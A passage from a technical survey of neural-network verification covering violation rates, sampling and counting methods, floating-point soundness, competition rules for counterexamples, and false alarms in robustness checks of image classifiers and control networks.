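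Prophecy also extracts patterns for failure, which come closer to showing where the network is unreliable. The most common pattern for errors of more than a metre covered 403 images, which fell into 24 unbroken sequences of up to 34 frames each. Kadron and colleagues highlighted the pixels that most affected the neurons in such a pattern. In one sequence, a blue line on the ground had probably interfered with the estimate. In another, no pixels stood out, which suggests that the network had no clear feature to work from. An engineer can act on descriptions like these, but they are statistical because Marabou couldn't handle a network of this type. On 2,777 test images, the network failed on more than 70 per cent of those that matched the best failure patterns.

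To get proofs, Kadron and colleagues used a much smaller network with 128 inputs. They took runs of consecutive images with the same activation pattern and drew the smallest box containing every image in each run. Marabou then searched the part of the box that matched the pattern for an input with an estimated distance above a set limit. With a limit of 10 metres, it proved that no such input existed for 33 of the 111 runs of at least five images. The longest run with a proof had 17 images at that limit, but only 9 at limits of 8 and 5 metres.

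The researchers would have liked to verify that the network's position estimates were correct, but nobody knows the aeroplane's true position for every possible image in a box. Verifying that the output stays within a fixed limit avoids this problem and doesn't require anything like Hypothesis 1. When such a proof fails with a counterexample, the region around the counterexample corresponds to a moment of taxiing when the network can estimate that the aeroplane is off the runway. The box includes every combination of pixel values between the extremes in the image sequence, most of which no camera would record. An engineer who wants to reproduce the problem would therefore do better to start from the original image sequence than from the counterexample.

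## How much of a region fails when one counterexample has been found?

If class A always scored 0.1 instead of 1 in the two-input classifier worked by hand above, a verifier would still return "violated" for the same box around (0.5, 0.5), with ε = 0.6. It might also return the same counterexample, the corner (1.1, −0.1). But the original classifier fails only in two small corner triangles with a combined area of 0.04, which is 2.8 per cent of the box's area of 1.44. The changed version fails wherever the inputs differ by more than 0.1, and its triangles have a combined area of 1.21, which is 84 per cent of the box.

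This share is the violation rate. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, define it as the number of inputs in a region that violate the property, divided by the number of all inputs in the region. They can count inputs because they round them to a fixed number of decimals. With continuous inputs, volume replaces the count:

violation rate = volume of the failing part / volume of the region

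A counterexample that isn't an exact tie shows only that the failure rate is above zero. The rate also depends on the region. For the original classifier and any ε above 0.5, it is (1 − 1/(2ε))², which gives 2.8 per cent at ε = 0.6, 25 per cent at ε = 1 and 81 per cent at ε = 5.

### Sampling, and failures too rare to sample

The way to estimate the failure rate with the least computation is to draw inputs uniformly from the region, run the network on each and record the share that fail. Of 10,000 draws from the box, about 278 would fail, and the estimate would usually be within 0.3 percentage points of the true rate. The error depends on the number of draws and the failure rate but not on the number of input dimensions, so this method works as well for images as for pairs of numbers.

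Uniform sampling stops working when failures are very rare, which is common in high-dimensional balls. For example, a classifier of 784-pixel images might respond equally to every pixel and change its label once the average pixel has brightened by half of ε. Gradient search brightens every pixel and finds a counterexample almost at once. Random changes mostly cancel out, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the violation rate is below 10⁻⁴², so nobody could draw enough uniform samples to hit a failure.

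*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates small failure rates with adaptive multi-level splitting, which builds on a 1951 technique for simulating particles. The method breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For each input, it computes a margin, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the centre's class. The input fails when this margin reaches zero. The algorithm draws 10,000 inputs, keeps the 1,000 with the highest margins and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the margin below the lowest among the 1,000 inputs it kept, and repeats the selection. Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last round multiplies it by the share of inputs that fail.

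In the two-input classifier, the first round keeps the 10 per cent of inputs that differ by more than about 0.82. Of these, 28 per cent differ by more than 1, so the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.28, or 2.8 per cent. Estimating a rate of 10⁻⁴² would take about 42 rounds.

Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had counterexamples and 328 did not. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling where failures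 were common enough to compare.

A graded measure can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no check would miss. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through training designed to make it provably robust at radius 0.1. During this training, the median violation rate over 50 test images fell at radius 0.2, but robustness at radius 0.3 began to worsen after about 20 passes through the data.

Sampling cannot prove that no failure exists. If the estimate is above zero, the run has found a real counterexample. If failures are impossible, the rounds would continue forever, so the user sets a minimum probability, and the algorithm returns zero once its running estimate drops below it. In the training experiment this minimum was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The search could miss a failing area that small, or one surrounded by inputs with low margins. Webb and colleagues add that the method may not suit cases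 with a deliberate attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. The distance to the closest counterexample may then matter more than how many there are.

### Exact counting

Marzari and colleagues' exact method needs only an ordinary complete verifier. It runs two queries on each box, one for an input that fails and one for an input that passes. If no input fails, the box has a failure rate of 0 per cent, and if none passes, the rate is 100 per cent. If the verifier finds both, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the queries on each half. At the end, it adds up the volumes of the boxes in which every input fails.

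On the two-input classifier this converges slowly, because the boxes have horizontal and vertical sides while the failing triangles have a diagonal one. Halving each side three times gives 64 squares, of which none fails throughout and six fail in part, so the failure rate is between 0 and 9.4 per cent. Five halvings give 1,024 squares, of which 20 fail throughout and 22 fail in part, which narrows the range to between 2.0 and 4.1 per cent. The halving would never end if the inputs were not rounded, because some squares would always straddle the diagonal.

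Exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It exceeded the 24-hour limit when the networks had five or ten inputs, and also on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and counting the counterexamples is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. The proof converts a logical formula into a network so that each assignment satisfying the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method for counting violations would also count satisfying assignments quickly. A guaranteed approximation doesn't help much, because a count that is correct to within a fixed factor still distinguishes zero from any positive count, so computing it is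 at least as hard as deciding whether a counterexample exists.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer a randomised method, CountingProVe. It samples some violating inputs, cuts the box at their median along one dimension, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, each violating input has had a 2⁻ˢ chance of surviving, wherever the cuts fell, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average. A single run can overshoot, so the method reduces each estimate by 1.4 per cent and takes the lowest of 350 runs, which gives a lower limit with 99.2 per cent confidence. Applying the same procedure to passing inputs gives an upper limit. Each limit has a 0.8 per cent chance of being wrong, so strictly the pair has a confidence of 98.4 per cent, slightly less than the 99 per cent in the paper.

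Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on an ACAS Xu property that requires "clear of conflict" never to be the least recommended advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property fails on 34 of the 45 networks. For one of these, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent after four hours. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such rates to choose the safest of several networks, but their intervals for five networks all overlap between 2.35 and 3.43 per cent, so these results don't support a ranking.

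Plain sampling estimates the failure rate faster and more precisely than CountingProVe. In a follow-up paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran a million random inputs through one of the same networks in 0.6 seconds, and 0.75 per cent of them failed. CountingProVe had taken more than four hours to place that rate between 0.45 and 5.01 per cent. Both results are statistical, but the error from a million draws is only about 0.02 percentage points. For a rate of this size, sampling seems to be enough unless one also needs to know where the failures are.

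### Boxes that probably pass

The follow-up paper addresses where the failures are. Its tool, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 inputs from a box. If they all pass, it lists the box as safe, and if they all fail, it lists the box as unsafe. If the results are mixed, it halves the box and repeats the test on each half. It stops halving at a minimum box width, ε (not the radius of a ball here), and puts boxes that are still mixed on neither list.

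If more than 0.5 per cent of a box fails, each draw from it has less than a 99.5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that all 3,500 draws pass is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Across 10,000 boxes, the chance that this happens even once is below one in a thousand. So, with 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of every "safe" box fails.

On one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe found 335 safe boxes covering 78.5 per cent of the region in 0.4 seconds. An exact count took 234 minutes and showed that 79.1 per cent of the region was safe. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe found safe boxes covering 64.7 per cent of the region in about a minute, compared with a sampling estimate of 67.6 per cent for the whole safe share.

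These boxes can still contain counterexamples. If failures filled 0.01 per cent of a region, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that all 3,500 samples passed, and ε-ProVe would then list the entire region as safe. It listed the entire region as safe for two networks, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed with a conventional verifier that neither had any violations, which the samples alone could not have established.

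ε-ProVe also comes with a guarantee about how much of the safe volume it finds, but this guarantee weakens quickly with dimension. Suppose that the safe part consists of boxes at least k minimum widths across. Lining a box up with the tool's grid can cost up to one minimum width at each end of every side, so with d inputs the guaranteed share is

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

For k = 10, this is 64 per cent with two inputs, 33 per cent with five and 0.7 per cent with 22. The result on the navigation network was far better than the guarantee, so the formula predicts performance poorly. But it does show that the guarantee is very weak for regions with many dimensions.

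### Proving how much passes

To prove that at most 10 per cent of a region fails, one has to find a set of passing inputs that covers at least 90 per cent of it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this in terms of the preimage of a label, which consists of all the inputs in the region that receive that label. An under-approximation lies entirely inside the preimage, so its volume is a minimum for the passing volume. An over-approximation contains the whole preimage and possibly some failing inputs, so it could cover 90 per cent of the region when much less than that passes. It can only prove that at least a certain share of the region fails, because every input outside it fails.

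PREMAP gets its approximations from CROWN's linear bounds. An ordinary check succeeds only if the lower bound on the lead of the centre's class is positive throughout the ball, but PREMAP keeps the part where that bound is positive. This part is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and every input in it provably passes. PREMAP then splits the region, computes tighter bounds on the pieces, and collects the polytopes until they cover enough volume.

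At ε = 0.6, CROWN's upper bound on B in the two-input classifier is 1.2. This is above A's score of 1 everywhere, so the first polytope is empty. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂, as before, makes the bounds exact, and the two resulting polytopes cover all of the passing part, which is 97.2 per cent of the box. Two pieces are thus enough to prove that the violation rate is at most 2.8 per cent, while 1,024 squares gave a limit of 4.1 per cent.

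The choice of what to split matters even more for images. With 784 pixels, cutting the box once along every dimension produces far too many pieces to check. Splitting on neurons is more practical, because one split can cut diagonally across many pixels, and in small balls many neurons don't need to be split. But Zhang and colleagues found that splitting the inputs needed fewer pieces for the low-dimensional controllers they tested.

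Zhang and colleagues proved in 5.6 seconds that a four-input collision-avoidance network gives the correct advice, "clear of conflict", on at least 90.8 per cent of one region. They took 429 seconds to reach 90 per cent for an eight-input controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. For a digit classifier with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, they aimed to cover 75 per cent of the passing part of a ball. This took 40 polytopes and 29 seconds at radius 0.07, and 563 polytopes and 366 seconds at radius 0.09. They estimated the size of the passing part by sampling, so the digit results don't prove that 75 per cent of the whole ball passes.

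On the same network at radius 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned no verdict within its 300-second limit, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered the whole ball, up to sampling error. Almost all of the ball's volume therefore passes, but a counterexample could still lie in a corner too small for the samples to hit, as in the imaginary classifier above.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a tool that gives up proof to cover more of the passing part with fewer pieces. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many shallow decision trees to predict the labels. Each tree divides the region into boxes by comparing individual input coordinates with thresholds. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that contain only passing examples, tests those with too few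 examples on fresh samples, and discards any box where a sample fails. To conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of a box fails, it needs 1,378 passing samples from that box.

The hardest task in the comparison was to cover 90 per cent of the preimage for an eight-input controller that flies one aircraft in formation with another.

| Tool | Pieces | Share of preimage covered | Failing inputs included | Time |
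|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Without the fresh samples, 3.4 per cent of the inputs in RF-ProVe's boxes failed. The formula for 1,378 samples covers only one box at a time, so with 136 boxes the separate risks could add up to 13.6 per cent. Marzari and colleagues left out image classifiers, arguing that boxes of pixel values have little meaning for safety analysis and that the rival tools already had trouble with eight inputs.

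### Regions where every input fails

Another approach is to start from the counterexamples and prove that a whole region around them fails, which gives a lower bound on the violation rate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called PARADE. It runs an attack many times near an image, collects counterexamples that share a wrong label, and fits a box around them. The box usually also contains some inputs that don't receive that label, so PARADE uses a verifier to try to prove that the whole box does. If the proof fails, PARADE uses the verifier's linear bound to decide which sides to trim. It trims each side separately, keeping the total width as large as it can, and repeats until the proof succeeds.

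On images with small changes in brightness, PARADE produced a region for 193 of 194 combinations of image and wrong label. Shrinking all sides by the same amount worked for only 141. For the largest network, which classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, the median region held about 10⁵⁷³ images and took about two minutes to find.

The ball contains far more images than that. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, and the radius of 0.008 lets each value take about five brightness levels. If only whole brightness levels count, the ball contains roughly 10²¹⁴⁷ images, so the region establishes only that the violation rate is at least one in 10¹⁵⁷⁴. An engineer can take any image in such a region as a further failure, but the region barely constrains the true rate, which may be much higher.

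A second experiment shows why proof can be worth having even when sampling finds failures almost everywhere, since an average over a whole region can hide places where the network is right. Dimitrov and colleagues used an existing sampling method to build 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits. On average, the network misclassified 95.5 per cent of the sampled images in each region. They then examined the corner of each region nearest to the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, the network misclassified fewer than half of the images, and in 9 it misclassified none.

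VERAPAK, another verifier, divides a region into safe and unsafe boxes. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how VERAPAK works through a queue of boxes. If a box contains a known counterexample, VERAPAK splits the box, sends the piece with the counterexample to a verifier and returns the other pieces to the queue. A box without a known counterexample goes straight to the verifier. If the verifier can't reach a result, VERAPAK splits the box and uses an attack to search the pieces for counterexamples.

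A box on the boundary between two labels might stay undecided however often VERAPAK splits it, so a badly designed program could run forever. A mistake in the splitting could also lose part of the region without anyone noticing. Davis and colleagues modelled the splitting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it terminates and that the pieces make up the whole original box. The proof assumes that the external verifier is correct. The proof also uses exact real numbers, while the actual program uses rounded ones. Because of these limits, they also tested the program on many generated inputs.

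VERAPAK labels a box unsafe after finding a single counterexample in it, so the volume of the unsafe boxes is not the volume that fails. In the two-input classifier, six of the 64 squares contain a counterexample. They cover 9.4 per cent of the box, more than three times the area that fails. The safe boxes are more informative, because subtracting their share of the volume from 100 per cent gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

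### Volume is not frequency

Marzari and colleagues describe the violation rate as the probability of violating the property. This is true if all inputs in the region are equally likely, which they rarely are in use. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the two-input classifier are readings from two sensors that measure the same temperature. The readings normally agree closely, so the classifier would almost never receive an input from the failing triangles. But if the second sensor got stuck at −0.1 while the temperature stayed above 0.9, every input would fall in one of those triangles, although the violation rate would still be 2.8 per cent.

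The choice of scale affects the rate too. Recording the distance between two aircraft on a logarithmic scale gives close encounters a larger share of the region's volume, which changes the rate for the same network. Webb and colleagues' method can use any distribution that a computer can sample from, not only the uniform one. If the distribution matches the inputs the system receives in use (its operational profile), the result estimates how often the property will fail in practice. For the two sensors, recorded readings from normal operation would give an estimate close to zero, and readings from the day of the fault would give one close to 100 per cent.

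## When is a counterexample a real error?

The violation rate counts every input that breaks the property, even if nobody would call the network's label a mistake. A counterexample is a real error only if the deployed network gives the input the label that the verifier reported and that label is wrong. Anyone with access to the deployed network can check the first condition by running the network on the input. The second takes judgement, since competent people may accept either label for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

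### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the two-input classifier worked by hand above, with ε = 0.6, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.00000001 is a counterexample because B's exact score is 1.00000001 and A's is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default in most machine learning software, B's score rounds to 1 and the tie goes to A, while in 64-bit arithmetic the label changes to B.

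Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Adding from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums between many cores, so the order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and sometimes from one run to the next.

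Szász and colleagues built sabotaged networks that exploit this. They took a digit classifier that was about 98 per cent accurate and added a neuron that sums fixed numbers like the ones above. The neuron's output varies with the precision or order of addition, and they connected it so that one possible output makes the network misclassify almost every image. One such network was 0.11 per cent accurate when the PyTorch library processed one image at a time on a graphics processor, and 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed ten at a time.

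They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the backdoors in two networks, one that reacts to precision and one that reacts to a rare order of addition. The rare order never occurred in the eight environments they tried, but the change of precision cut accuracy to 0.11 per cent. An ordinary network has no such backdoor neuron, so rounding should matter mainly where two scores nearly tie.

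A proof about the real-valued function may not hold for the deployed network. To check a counterexample, an analyst has to run it in the deployment environment, with the same precision, library, hardware and batch size, and repeat the run a few times if the order of addition varies. Szász and colleagues similarly argue that an attack tests the deployed network only if its search runs on the deployed implementation.

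The system must also be able to receive the input. If a camera supplies 256 brightness levels, a pixel value of 0.5013 in a counterexample rounds to 128/255, or about 0.5020. Rounding hundreds of pixels can undo the change of label or push the image slightly outside the ball, so the rounded image needs its own check. An analyst can avoid many borderline cases by having the verifier search for an input where the rival class scores higher by a clear margin.

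### Verifying the program instead

Another option is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). Its exact value never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A verifier that works with real numbers would correctly prove that the function never decreases, even though the program's output sometimes does.

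Software verifiers can find such errors in principle, but they perform poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues assembled 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and ran eight leading tools on them. On average, the tools gave the right verdict for 11 per cent of the programs, the wrong one for 3 per cent and none for the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools also could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, running the compiled program on a counterexample is a far better way to test it than trying to verify the program.

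### Borderline cases in the competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP need a fixed rule for deciding whether a counterexample is valid. In earlier years, they accepted small violations of the constraints to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem by slightly enlarging the region, which could then contain a counterexample even if the original region had none. As a result, a tool that proved the property and a tool that refuted it could both be right.

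Under the 2026 rule, the input must lie inside the region, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the outputs against the original constraints. If the outputs satisfy the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct. If they miss by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate category. The organisers don't penalise the tool that found it, but they also don't use the result to penalise a tool that answered "unsat".

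The two-input classifier shows why the separate category is useful. At ε = 0.49998 the classifier is robust within the ball, but at the corner (0.99998, 0.00002) B scores 0.99996, only 0.00004 less than A. A tool that returned this corner as a counterexample would be wrong by an amount that could easily come from rounding. Under the new rule, neither that tool nor one that correctly proved the property is penalized.

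The rule makes the verdict repeatable, but the reference run is also rounded, and Ladner and colleagues accept that a different implementation might classify the closest cases differently. Their published error counts combine both kinds of wrong answer with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how common invalid counterexamples are. The counts range from zero for five of the thirteen tools to 955 for Agate, an early version of a new verifier.

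### Tests with known answers

To measure false counterexamples, one needs regions that are certain to contain none. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, constructed 225 of them. One of their designs can be shown with two neurons. Write d for x₁ − x₂, choose a small positive number γ, and let

score A = max(ReLU(γ + d), ReLU(γ − d))

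score B = 0

The quantities γ + d and γ − d always add up to 2γ, so at least one of them is γ or more, and A wins everywhere. A verifier that treats the neurons as independent must allow for both being zero, which makes the proof hard to find.

For another group of regions, Troxell and colleagues computed a small network's critical radius by integer programming and set ε just below it, for instance at 0.999 times that radius, so that no counterexample could exist. Several verifiers still reported counterexamples. Over all 225 regions, Marabou reported false counterexamples five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT never did. These made up 8 of the five tools' 773 verdicts, or about 1 per cent, and were mostly due to numerical tolerances. The rate on ordinary images is probably lower, because many of these regions were deliberately set close to a boundary.

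The known answers are slightly uncertain. The critical radii come from an optimiser with numerical tolerances. For 22 regions in networks that compute polynomials, Troxell and colleagues established robustness only by a numerical search that found no boundary inside the region.

They also found a bug that hid real counterexamples. In untargeted checks, one verifier tested the other classes in turn, but a preliminary stage returned only the result for the last one. If an earlier class could win and the last could not, the tool reported the network as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

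### Labels that a person would accept

Suppose the deployed network does give the reported label. The next step is to compare that label with what the changed image shows. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, do this with an oracle, a function O that returns the set of acceptable labels for any input. The set can have more than one member, because some images resemble several classes. For a counterexample x′,

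x′ is a false alarm if label(x′) is in O(x′), and a real error if it is not

In one example, α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network read it as a 6. The altered digit does look like a 6, so the oracle accepts both labels and the counterexample is a false alarm. In another, the network read an altered 1 as a 3, which is a real error because a person would still see only a 1.

People cannot inspect thousands of images for every study, so Afzal and colleagues approximated the oracle with ensembles of other classifiers, nine for the MNIST digits and thirteen for the CIFAR-10 photographs. An ensemble accepts a label if at least three of the nine classifiers, or four of the thirteen, choose it. If no label gets enough votes, the threshold drops, and as a last resort the ensemble takes the most confident answer.

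They drew 1,000 images from each data set and ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for each, at the radii used in VNN-COMP.

| Network | Radius | Counterexamples | False alarms (by ensemble) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.03 | 695 | 48 | 6.9% |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.05 | 881 | 49 | 5.6% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.03 | 340 | 30 | 8.8% |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.05 | 584 | 33 | 5.7% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.03 | 313 | 16 | 5.1% |
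| MNIST, 6 layers | 0.05 | 507 | 14 | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.03 | 615 | 12 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.03 | 691 | 18 | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.03 | 925 | 45 | 4.9% |

The paper's headline rates, 6.9 per cent for MNIST and 1.95 per cent for CIFAR-10, each come from one network at one radius. Pooling all the counterexamples gives 5.7 per cent (190 of 3,320) and 3.4 per cent (75 of 2,231). Afzal and colleagues suggest that the rate is higher for MNIST because many digits resemble more than one class. The pooled rate is still higher for MNIST, but the gap is much smaller.

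The CIFAR-10 figure needs some caution because the results cover 667 and 737 images for two of the networks but all 1,000 for the wide one, which supplied 45 of the 75 false alarms. The researchers probably left out images that the first two networks already misclassified but kept such images for the wide network. Without the wide network, the pooled rate is 2.3 per cent.

On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.03 to 0.05 added 624 counterexamples but only two false alarms, even though larger perturbations change the picture more. This fits the idea that false alarms come mostly from digits that were ambiguous to begin with. Such digits lie close to a boundary between classes, so a small radius is enough to find a counterexample for them.

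### How far to trust an ensemble

Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. If several members of an ensemble misclassify an altered image in the same way as the network under test, the ensemble will accept the wrong label and miss a real error. Afzal and colleagues also judged the counterexamples by eye for one network from each data set, which provides some evidence of how often this happens.

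For the two-layer MNIST network at radius 0.03, the ensemble labelled 48 counterexamples as false alarms, but 13 of them were real errors. It labelled another 647 as real errors, but 44 of them were false alarms. Correcting these labels gives 35 + 44 = 79 false alarms among 695 counterexamples, or 11.4 per cent. The paper gives 12.86 per cent, but it also puts the share of real errors at 88.63 per cent, which agrees with 11.4. For the base CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives 35 of 615, or 5.7 per cent.

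| | MNIST, 2 layers | CIFAR-10, base |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors (by eye) | 616 | 580 |
| of which the ensemble excused | 13 | 4 |
| False alarms (by eye) | 79 | 35 |
| of which the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |

So shared mistakes do occur, but the ensembles wrongly dismissed only about 2 per cent of the real errors as false alarms on MNIST and less than 1 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their main fault was missing more than half of the actual false alarms, so the ensemble-based rates in the first table are probably too low. This evidence covers two networks, and Afzal and colleagues don't report how many people judged the images or whether the judges already knew the ensemble's result. An ensemble whose members closely resemble the network under test might dismiss far more real errors.

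Discarding every counterexample that an ensemble classifies as spurious would still be unwise, because 13 of 48 such counterexamples on MNIST were real errors. A person can check 48 images in a few minutes, and the ensemble is more useful for choosing which images to check than for replacing the person.

### Searching for a less excusable label

A verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, even if a much clearer error lies elsewhere in the same ball. Afzal and colleagues therefore changed the query. They first ask the ensemble for the set of acceptable labels at the centre, E(x₀), and then search for an input whose label falls outside that set:

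there is an x in Ball(x₀, ε) and a class i outside E(x₀) with s(x, i) ≥ s(x, j) for every j in E(x₀)

For one handwritten 7, the ensemble accepted both 1 and 7. The ordinary search had returned an image that the network labelled 1, while the revised search found one that it labelled 8. (Other methods have an expert specify in advance which classes may be confused.)

The revised search produced 682 counterexamples on the two-layer MNIST network at radius 0.03. People judged 22 of them (3.2 per cent) to be false alarms.

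| | Ordinary query | Revised query |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors (by eye) | 616 | 660 |
| False alarms (by eye) | 79 | 22 |
| Verified | 294 | 307 |
| Timed out | 4 | 4 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary local robustness is too conservative and that verifiers fail to certify networks experts would trust. Their figures only modestly support this. With the revised query, false alarms fell by 57, but real errors rose by 44 and verified balls by only 13. On balance, most of the balls that produced a false alarm also contained a real error. An engineer who dismisses a false alarm should therefore run the revised query before concluding that the region is safe.

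The revised query can still raise false alarms, because it uses the labels the ensemble accepts for the original digit, not for the counterexample. If the ensemble accepts only 0 for the original and the verifier turns it into a convincing 6, the query counts an answer of 6 as an error. Some of the remaining 22 may be false alarms of this kind. A "verified" result is also a weaker guarantee than before, since it allows the network to switch between any of the labels the ensemble accepted.

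Afzal's doctoral thesis, *From Counterexamples to Confidence* (2026), proposes a filter based on the network's own confidence, the probability that softmax assigns to the chosen label. The verifier ignores counterexamples below a set confidence, on the grounds that a person should handle such cases anyway. One network classified a photograph of an aeroplane correctly with 91 per cent confidence, and a perturbation of 0.007 changed the label to "automobile" with 22 per cent confidence. The filter would ignore this counterexample but keep one in which a network labelled an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99 per cent confidence.

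Labelling the aeroplane a car is still an error when the network's confidence is low, however, and ignoring it is reasonable only if the deployed system passes uncertain cases to a person. A high-confidence label that differs from the original may be correct, for example when a 0 has been altered to look like a 6 and the network labels it a 6.

### Counterexamples that no classifier can avoid

Some counterexamples would remain even if training were perfect. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is A below 0.5 and B above it. A perfect classifier changes its label at exactly 0.5. The ball of radius ε = 0.1 around any input between 0.4 and 0.6 crosses that point, so a verifier will report a counterexample for 20 per cent of the inputs. For the input 0.45, for instance, it might return 0.52, which the classifier correctly labels B. Moving the boundary doesn't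 help, because no classifier can be both correct and locally robust on more than 80 per cent of these inputs.

Real classes often overlap as well as touch. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If some images like this are cats and others are dogs, every classifier will get some of them wrong. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error:

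Bayes error = average over inputs of (1 − probability of the most likely class)

Zhang and Sun use a strict definition of robustness, which requires the classifier to agree with every label that could be true anywhere in the ball around an input. An input with two possible labels can never meet this definition, because either label will sometimes be wrong. The share of inputs that cannot be robust is therefore at least the share with an uncertain label.

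This leads to a simple lower limit. With K classes, the most likely class has a probability of at least 1/K, so an uncertain input adds at most (K − 1)/K to the Bayes error. The share of uncertain inputs must then be at least

K/(K − 1) × Bayes error

If the Bayes error is 5 per cent, at least 10 per cent of inputs cannot be robust when there are two classes, and at least 5.6 per cent when there are ten. The true share is usually larger and grows with ε, because an input also cannot be robust if its ε-ball contains another input whose class is uncertain.

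Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. Zhang and Sun estimate that no network can exceed 67.49 per cent on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy achieved by a trained network rose from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023, and a network used for one of the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks has reached 66.04 per cent at radius 2/255.

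The existence of a limit follows from the argument, but its position is much less certain. To calculate it, Zhang and Sun had to use a limited set of photographs to estimate how the images of each class are distributed in 3,072 dimensions. Under the strict definition, if every photograph had even a one-in-a-million chance of showing something else, every label would be uncertain and no classifier would count as robust anywhere. An oracle that accepts several labels is less strict, because it treats a switch between two plausible labels as a false alarm.

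A limit on the overall rate doesn't show which counterexamples are unavoidable, so it isn't grounds for dismissing any particular one. It also doesn't seem to explain most of them, since people judged 89 per cent of the counterexamples for the two-layer MNIST network, and 94 per cent of those for the base CIFAR-10 network, to be plain mistakes.

### Verified regions with the wrong label

A network can also pass a check it should fail. In the one-dimensional example, suppose training puts the boundary at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The ball of radius 0.1 around 0.45 runs from 0.35 to 0.55, and the network labels all of it A. A verifier will prove the ball robust, and the label at the centre is correct. But every input between 0.5 and 0.55, a quarter of the ball, should be labelled B.

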